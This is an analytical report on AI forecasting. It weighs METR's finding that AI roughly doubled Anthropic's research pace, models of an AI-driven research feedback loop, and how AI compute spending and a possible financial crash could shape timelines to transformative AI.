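In a typical run of the repaired version that matches the 1.7-fold acceleration, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that models designed for them in November. Designing tests is only one kind of research, and METR was evaluating public models while Anthropic uses stronger ones internally. Still, this is the most direct public check on AI's research judgement.

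Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in that community still think the most extreme dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

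### From AI research to everything else

The November forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI within months of each other. They assume that an AI that is superb at AI research will soon be superb at everything else, and most of the argument for transformative AI within years depends on this assumption. The forecasters acknowledge that their model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

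A good reason to make the assumption is that improving AI at whatever it does badly is a problem in AI research. If models learn medicine or law too slowly from the available examples, a superhuman AI researcher could look for a method that needs fewer examples. It could also run many more attempts than a human team, as far as its supply of chips allowed.

Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer largely supporting METR's findings, thinks forecasters have inferred too much from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from mastering AI research to mastering other fields. They expect AI companies to run short of things that research can't supply quickly, such as data from fields outside AI. METR measured AI's contribution to AI research at one company, so its report has no bearing on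 that dispute. Someone who thought in October that AI would master AI research and then stall elsewhere has no reason to change their mind.

AI research suits AI unusually well because experiments often give results within days and AI companies already own the data. A lawyer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a contract was well drafted. An AI could learn from old cases, but many of experts' judgements are never written down.

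How much such shortages matter depends on how long they last. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived at the end of 2027 and the remaining fields took three more years, top-expert-dominating AI would come around the end of 2030. A delay of decades would require obstacles that better learning methods, huge revenues and a large workforce of AI researchers couldn't overcome. Physical work is the most plausible obstacle, but it would delay only transformative AI in the full sense, not top-expert-dominating AI.

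## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 depend heavily on one investigation of one company. On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the extra speed came from AI. If both conclusions are right, the feedback loop behind the shortest timelines has already started. But the evidence that progress has sped up is stronger than the evidence about the cause, and even if the loop has started, it may not be strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

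### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for each kind of training, headcount, records of how staff used AI, and its own forecasts for future models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

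The unreleased models matter because Anthropic's researchers were working with them while outsiders could test only older ones. METR calls three of them Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express. These three finished training between July and October.

METR hadn't expected a large acceleration. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on computing power, so a marked speed-up should require remarkable growth in some other input. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is therefore unlikely to have simply found what it was looking for. But a result that surprises the people who know a subject best is also more likely than most to be a mistake, and METR's own team disagreed about it, although most of the staff who worked on the project agree with the headline finding.

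### How much faster

METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing how fast Anthropic's scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, grew before and after October 2025. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method, which matters at least as much. When METR varied the method, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

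| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, all developers' models together | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

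Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR included newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Estimates would rise in this way if progress were still accelerating.

The lowest single figure in the table, 1.4, comes from fitting one trend line to every company's models. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, making its recent improvement look bigger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to its progress. Public scores across the industry support the smaller number, since the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen quickly since 2024 without clearly speeding up again in 2026.

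METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can mark. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned it may be overstating its findings if messier work hasn't sped up as much. Most work in an economy is messy, so progress could double its pace on AECI and speed up much less towards transformative AI.

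The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and found that AECI had at times grown more slowly than AI's effects on real work. Together, the figures make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't establish that it is twofold.

### What AI contributed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing, but its growth didn't speed up. This removes the most obvious alternative explanation, because bigger training runs have driven much of AI's progress so far.

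METR's guess that about 80 per cent of the acceleration is due to AI applies to the pace in October 2026. Other factors probably mattered a good deal when progress first sped up in late 2025, and AI's contribution grew afterwards. If METR is right about this sequence, AI's share of the whole year's extra progress must be smaller than 80 per cent.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly helps researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR thought the interviews and surveys pointed to roughly a doubling of progress, but warned that they were hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted much of METR's other reasoning about the cause.

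Little direct evidence is public, so outsiders have tested METR's conclusion indirectly. They calculate how much AI would have to help researchers for that conclusion to be true, then ask whether that much help is believable.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, considers what doubling the pace of overall progress would require. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must supply all the extra growth in effective compute, so their rate of improvement must more than double.

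How much more methods must contribute depends on their earlier share of progress. Doubling total progress requires three times as much from methods if they used to supply half of it, or two and a half times as much if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

She then estimates the labour this would take. Researchers need to test their ideas, which uses experiment compute. Cotra assumes a simple rule in which labour and experiment compute matter equally:

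rate at which methods improve = √(labour × experiment compute)

All three quantities are expressed as multiples of their old levels. If experiment compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in the rate at which methods improve. Doubling that rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives her range of 4 to 9.

Her last step raises the number again, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new method then takes more work to find. In the past, hiring and growing computing power made up for this. Hiring hasn't sped up to match the new pace, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold progress at double the old rate. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, Anthropic now needs a labour uplift of perhaps 10 times, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible.

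The answer is extremely sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's method to other values of that estimate, assuming that AI caused all of the acceleration and that methods previously supplied half of all progress. It leaves out her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress | Methods must improve | Labour must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times |
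| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the required labour uplift rises from less than threefold to twenty-five-fold. A very good tool could provide the smaller uplift, but the larger one would leave human effort a small part of the research.

### What researchers report about themselves

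Anthropic's staff say that AI now makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 10. She finds the match surprisingly good, but it only weakly supports her estimate, because her method gives anything from 3 to 25 within METR's range, and because of how Anthropic collected the reports.

These estimates came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR treated them as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into the answers, and a person who finishes their tasks faster doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Someone may write code in a tenth of the time and then wait for a colleague's decision or for an experiment to finish.

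METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report in a May review. It thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and earlier research showing that people estimate such effects badly.

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. It made them 19 per cent slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. People can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Most of the programmers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than today's models, so the trial has no bearing on whether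 AI helps now.

Measures of output can overstate how much AI speeds up research. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. It admitted that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain, and the median estimate in a poll of 130 of its researchers was about fourfold. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research, because much of research is deciding what is worth coding.

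Changes in the reported figures may be more informative than the figures themselves. The October figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the doubling could be accurate even though the 12 is too high. But they may exaggerate more when a new model impresses them.

Tadepalli used a labour uplift of 7 in his earlier explanation of METR's findings, meaning that AI made researchers seven times as fast. That was enough to account for an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6 times. He has since rejected the figure because, under his assumptions, it implies that a company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

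The 98 per cent figure assumes that making everybody seven times as fast is about equal to having 50 times as many people, since large teams duplicate work and some thinking has to happen in sequence. Cotra accepts a similar implication, writing that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. Tadepalli sees this kind of implication as a reason to doubt the uplift, whereas Cotra thinks it shows how strange the situation has become.

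Tadepalli reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median answer was 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount. He calculates that these answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 per cent. He expects the true effect to be a little larger.

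Asking people what they would give up is probably better than asking for a multiple, because they can picture the loss. Tadepalli suspects that many who claim to be 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100 per cent more productive. The OpenAI answers are still guesses about a hypothetical choice, and they come from a different company. They also measure the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so they understate the gain over working without AI. But GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model, is roughly the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began around then.

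### Other explanations

If AI's help is much smaller than Cotra's figure, something else must have sped up Anthropic's research. Tadepalli's main candidate is experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which Cotra's calculation assumes stayed on trend.

Extra chips would sharply reduce the labour needed. For methods to improve three times as fast under Cotra's rule, the multipliers on labour and experiment compute must have a product of nine. If experiment compute is at twice its trend level, labour has to rise only 4.5 times, and at three times the trend it has to rise only threefold. Tadepalli gets a similar effect from a model by Greenblatt, in which doubling experiment compute alone makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, compared with 1.21 times under Cotra's simpler rule.

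He thinks a large increase in experiment compute is very likely. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, since each chip now tests better ideas. He expects experiment compute to be roughly as important as AI's help.

In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute explains about 30 per cent of a twofold acceleration. If further increases have the same proportional effect, Anthropic would need about three times as much experiment compute as the trend predicts to explain half. If AI contributed 80 per cent, as METR guesses, and experiment compute contributed the rest, that compute would have been about one and a half times the trend. So Tadepalli's point could easily bring AI's share down to 70 per cent, but an even split would require an unusually large shift of chips towards research.

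In a sense, the extra experiments are also due to AI, because on Tadepalli's account the company added them in response to AI's help. Whether to credit AI with them is partly a matter of definition when explaining the past year, but it matters a great deal for forecasting the next few, because an AI lab can move chips from serving customers to research once or twice but can't keep doubling research's share.

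Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. If better internal models were giving Anthropic and OpenAI a large research advantage, a company with weaker models should fall steadily behind. Six months ago, Google's best public model was far behind its rivals', and some observers no longer counted Google among the leaders. Its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, now do very well on benchmarks, although Google reports no significant end-to-end speedup in its research. Tadepalli concludes that AI's help isn't yet decisive in the competition between these companies.

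A company can catch up for many reasons, including more chips and ideas learned from competitors. Google may also have had more room to improve and easier gains available. Tadepalli acknowledges that the gap between the companies' internal models may not have closed. His argument is stronger against the idea that today's leader will permanently pull ahead than against METR's claim that Anthropic has sped up.

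### When a loop accelerates

Even if METR is right about the pace and the cause, AI progress could still return to its old speed. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive and then improves no further. Cotra's rule gives about 3.2 times the research effort, which is the square root of ten. Suppose also that methods normally improve threefold a year, and that each doubling of their quality takes twice as much effort as the one before. Methods would then improve very quickly for a while, slow down as ideas got harder to find, and end up about 3.2 times as good as they would otherwise have been. Research would stay about one year ahead of schedule, which by itself would barely affect a forecast of decades.

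To keep accelerating, better AI must produce enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into stages:

more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

Each stage can have a number. With the stock of chips fixed, all further gains in capability come from software. Let m be the doublings of research labour that come from one doubling of software efficiency, let p be the doublings of total research effort that come from one doubling of labour, and let r be the doublings of software efficiency that come from one doubling of research effort accumulated over time. Progress keeps accelerating if

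m × p × r > 1

In the simplest case, doubling software efficiency doubles research input, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Then m × p equals 1 and the condition becomes

r > 1

Each doubling of research input must yield more than one doubling of software. The number of doublings it yields, r, is 1 ÷ β in the AI Futures Project's equation, where β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

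If the product is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last unless outside resources such as chips keep growing. The answer can easily flip, as an invented example shows. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency gives two doublings of labour (m = 2), and r is 1.2. If labour and experiments matter equally, p is one half and the product is 1.2, so progress accelerates. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the product is 0.8 and progress slows.

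Davidson thinks METR's findings are most informative about m. AI's contribution to research labour rose a great deal while capability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress. He would have expected that much extra labour to require a larger gain in capability, so he now considers this stage much stronger than he used to. His reasoning assumes the large labour uplift is real, so Tadepalli's objections to that uplift also count against his reasoning.

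He changed his mind only slightly about p, the stage at which a shortage of chips would hold research back. If a research cycle used to take ten days, five on people's work and five waiting for experiments, researchers who work ten times as fast would finish in five and a half days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even infinitely fast researchers would need the five days of waiting, so the speed-up could never exceed two. If only two of the ten days went on waiting, researchers ten times as fast would achieve a speed-up of 3.6 and the limit would be five, whereas Cotra's square-root rule has no limit.

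If AI is making methods at Anthropic improve two or three times as fast, the most pessimistic views of this bottleneck are wrong. Davidson finds more moderate versions plausible, in which scarce compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. A single year at double speed wouldn't show whether these are right, because it is far below that limit.

The year also can't show what happens when computing power stops growing, because Anthropic's training compute kept increasing throughout. Erdil doubts a software-only explosion partly because he thinks important methods emerge only at larger scales, and Davidson thinks he may be right about scale. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would seriously hold back progress over the next twelve months, which is weak evidence against Erdil's view. But METR isn't confident in that conclusion. Its understanding of the bottlenecks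 changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several of them.

Davidson points out that if AI didn't cause the faster progress, and hiring and experiment compute didn't speed up either, then the same research effort must be producing more than it used to. That would make r larger, which would also make an explosion more likely once AI does take over the research. Sceptics about AI's role may overlook this implication. Tadepalli can avoid it because he thinks experiment compute did grow faster.

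Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson is more cautious than the AI Futures Project. He thinks the METR report is strong evidence for shorter timelines to automating AI research and moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards, which "could still go either way". He also thinks automating AI research would make progress much faster even if that progress did not keep accelerating.

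Tadepalli objects that mastery of AI research may not carry over to medicine, law or physical work. This objection would stand even if m, p and r were all known and their product were well above 1, because the loop covers only AI research.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so. METR could publish its broad conclusions, but not most of its best evidence. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

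Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially valuable and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

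Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

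The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

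METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic is above or below two. Both public statements are consistent with the same underlying numbers, and an investor or regulator who read only the August report would have had little idea how close the company thought it was.

On 5 November McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the threshold. It would help outsiders most to know how quickly Anthropic's experiment compute has grown since 2024. If compute stayed close to trend, Tadepalli's main alternative fails, and it becomes much harder to avoid the conclusion that the labour uplift was large. If it tripled relative to trend, AI may have supplied only about half of the acceleration, with the rest coming from the extra compute, which Anthropic has to buy.

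## Spending, computing power and a financial crash

AI companies buy more computing power every year, and they now fund much of it by borrowing and issuing new shares. Computing power can't keep growing this fast for long. Many forecasters therefore expect transformative AI either by about 2030, while the fast growth lasts, or much later. A financial crash could end the growth early.

### Why 2030 matters

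Nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI requires. Each tenfold increase might be enough, so the chance of a breakthrough in any one year depends on how much computing power grows that year.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training compute needed for transformative AI lies somewhere within the next ten tenfold increases, with a 10 per cent chance that it falls in each one. Training compute grows fivefold a year from January 2027 until the end of 2030. Then spending levels off, and compute grows by a factor of only 1.4 a year, the rate at which chips improve.

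| Period | Growth in training compute | Chance of a breakthrough each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2030 | 5 times a year | 7% |
| From 2031 | 1.4 times a year | 1.5% |

This forecast gives a 28 per cent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030, but that chance takes another 19 years to double. The median is early 2046. If fivefold growth had continued, the median would have been early 2034, even with the same assumptions about what AI requires.

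The example leaves out better methods. If they triple what each chip can do every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year before 2031 and 4.2-fold afterwards. The yearly chance then falls by a little under half instead of almost four-fifths. So the case for "2030 or much later" is strong only if research slows down when growth in computing power does. It probably would to some extent, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. But METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had sped up while training compute kept growing at its old rate. If AI caused that speedup, the drop in the yearly chance after 2030 may be smaller than the argument assumes.

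A company can also bring forward some later progress by making an unusually big increase in training compute, but it can't repeat that with every model. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. He thought such an increase was one of the likelier reasons for the model's strong results.

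### How long the growth can last

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that leading labs could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for only another one to two years. The value of OpenAI's chips was growing about 2.2-fold a year, so part of the increase in training compute had to come from using a larger share of the chips for training, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent.

The power supply has kept up with AI's demand so far. In 2025 the largest AI computing site, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. By September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

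| Input | Latest figure | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | growing at its old rate at Anthropic, October 2026 | slower from 2026 or 2027 |
| Largest data centre | 946 megawatts, September 2026 | larger sites usually take two to three years |
| World stock of AI chips | equal to 16 million H100s, end of 2025; tripled that year | growth of 1.7 times a year after 2027 |
| Memory chips | shipments through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents | factories will have little capacity left to switch from other devices after 2027 |

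In a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The outlook for chips suggests a similar date.

Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. If that spending kept growing by 84 per cent a year, it would reach about $8.4 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7 per cent of today's world output. Like the growth in Nvidia's sales, this growth can't last unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

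Bank of America expects the biggest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If the bank is counting roughly the same companies, that is growth of a little under 60 per cent, so spending would grow more slowly even if nothing went wrong.

### The time it takes to build

Epoch AI had another reason to expect a slowdown. Developers can rent small amounts of computing power within days, but larger amounts require new data centres, then new power plants and eventually new chip factories. The lead time, from planning a project to using the result, gets longer at each stage.

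| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

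Lead times matter because investors are uncertain. If they were sure that a thousandfold increase would pay off, they could order all of it at once. Epoch AI expected them to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait to see what the resulting AI earned before deciding on the next one, so longer projects would delay each further increase.

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and on the existing trend it would have $1 trillion worth by about 2030. Allowing for lead times, Epoch AI put the date at about 2035.

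That delay reaches five years because the added lead times accumulate, even though going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. At 2.2-fold growth a year, the increase takes a little over five yearly steps, and each step adds about four months to the lead time. If the first step takes four months longer than it used to, the second eight months longer, and so on, five steps take about five extra years. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch AI implies that a tenfold increase adds eight months to the lead time, and says that four months is plausible. By the same rough method, those figures give delays of about three and a half years and a little under two years.

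Investors have waited less than Epoch AI expected before committing money. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend more than $1.6 trillion on computing power, most of it long before anyone can know what it will earn. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days. But Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. This is the kind of delay Epoch AI described, though a very small one.

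### Who is paying

Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had taken in $144.3 billion more than they spent. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

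Three of the four companies are now spending more than they take in. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined outflow of $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with an inflow of $36.4 billion a year before. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over.

Borrowing covers part of the difference. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. The $218 billion equals about 44 per cent of what the four largest spenders invested over those months. This overstates the share that debt paid for, because the investment total excludes Oracle and companies also borrow to repay older loans. The bond figure also excludes leases and smaller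 companies' debts.

The weak point is those smaller companies, "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. Blake (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Hits $51B, Nasdaq Drops 2.1%*, reports that the International Monetary Fund examined 14 deals made since 2023 and found about $650 billion of debt that depended on $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a few large customers couldn't pay what they had promised, many lenders would lose money at once.

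OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest customers. Anthropic's accounts are public because it listed on the stock market in November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) takes its figures from the company's amended filing of 2 November. OpenAI hasn't listed, and its figures come from press reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
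|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Operating result | steep loss, amount not public | loss of $0.57bn |
| Cash and similar, end of September | over $130bn | $131.8bn |
| Spending commitments | about $750bn by the end of the decade | $895.4bn, with $69.8bn due within 12 months |

Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months is an accounting charge. Investors had lent the company money that they could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, the right to exchange the loans for them did too, and accounting rules required the company to record that increase as a loss.

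Anthropic's operations come close to paying for themselves. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and brought in $16.3 billion, or about 55 cents of computing for every dollar of revenue, according to figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A year earlier it spent two dollars on computing for every dollar of revenue. The listing and a private sale of shares raised another $107.3 billion. Together with its existing cash, that would cover the $69.8 billion due in the next year more than three times over. But the full $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic is counting on much more growth.

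OpenAI looks weaker. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report, puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below the company's own outlook. Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's commitments average almost $190 billion a year over four years, so it needs much faster growth, a lot of new money or easier terms from its suppliers.

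### From share prices to research

A fall in share prices doesn't switch off any computers. It slows research through several steps, and each one takes time.

Lenders act first by asking for higher interest or refusing to lend. In mid-October CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded 16 per cent. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* reports that by 25 November the yield was almost 18 per cent and the cost of insuring against defaults by Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave had reached a record. A company that borrows $1 billion at 8 per cent and repays it over five years pays about $250 million a year. At 18 per cent it pays $320 million, so a data centre has to earn 28 per cent more to cover the same loan.

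Builders then postpone or cancel the projects that no longer pay. They usually finish those that are well under way, because they have already spent most of the money and a half-built data centre earns nothing. Lead times are typically one to three years, so a credit squeeze at the end of 2026 would reduce the supply of computing power mainly in 2028 and 2029.

Finally, AI labs have to divide fewer chips between customers and research. A lab short of money would probably serve its customers first. Suppose it had planned for 150 units of computing power, 90 for customers and 60 for research, but gets only 110. If customers still need 90, research gets 20, so a drop of about a quarter in the total cuts research computing by two-thirds. If the crash also drives customers away, the lab will have spare chips for research but less money to run them.

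The first of these steps had begun by December 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then fell. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects a sharp drop in early November to voters' support for limits on data centres. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of Nasdaq's largest companies, was briefly 20 per cent below its peak, and an index of chip companies was more than 43 per cent below its June record. An analyst at the bank MUFG told The Irish Times (*US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026) that the real problem was higher interest rates, which were undermining confidence in how companies pay for AI. OpenAI recently cut the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it was seeking.

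There is little sign of the next step so far. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter to October and expects its total sales to rise again in the following quarter. The German investor report *Nvidia kassiert 60 Milliarden Dollar von den Hyperscalern* takes this as a sign that orders continue unchecked. The four big spenders have barely changed their plans for the year. But both pieces of evidence predate the worst of the sell-off, and companies could hardly have cancelled much by then. The plans they announce in early 2027 will be a better test.

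Investors haven't abandoned AI altogether. Anthropic completed the largest stock-market listing on record during the sell-off. Its shares briefly fell below their offer price of $83, but by 3 December they were 45 per cent above it. The S&P 500, a broader index of American shares, ended November 7.3 per cent higher than it began the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*.

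### What happened after the dot-com boom

The closest precedent is the crash of internet and telecommunications companies that began in March 2000. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78 per cent of its value by October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. American companies cut spending on computers, communications equipment and software by less, perhaps 10 to 15 per cent over two years, although telecommunications companies cut theirs by more than half.

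Chip sales are the best comparison for AI. Worldwide, they fell by 32 per cent in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, and were flat in 2002. By 2004 they had passed their 2000 level. Chips also kept getting better throughout the slump, so buyers got more computing power for each dollar.

The table estimates how the same fall would affect AI. It assumes that the world's stock of AI chips triples in 2026, reaching the equivalent of 48 million H100s. Without a crash, the stock triples again in 2027 and then grows by a factor of 1.7 each year. In the middle column, spending on new chips from 2027 follows the path of chip sales from 2001 to 2004. In the last column, spending falls by 60 per cent and stays at that level. The table also assumes that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before, and that no chips wear out.

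| End of year | No crash | Spending as in 2001–04 | Spending down 60% for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 48 million | 48 million | 48 million |
| 2027 | 144 million | 78 million | 66 million |
| 2028 | 245 million | 122 million | 91 million |
| 2029 | 416 million | 193 million | 126 million |
| 2030 | 708 million | 321 million | 175 million |

How long a fall in spending lasts matters more than how large it is at first. After a repeat of the 2001 slump, the world would have less than half as much computing power in 2030 as it would without a crash. That is still almost seven times today's amount, and only about a year and a half behind where it would otherwise be. The permanent cut would leave the world more than two and a half years behind, and the gap would keep growing.

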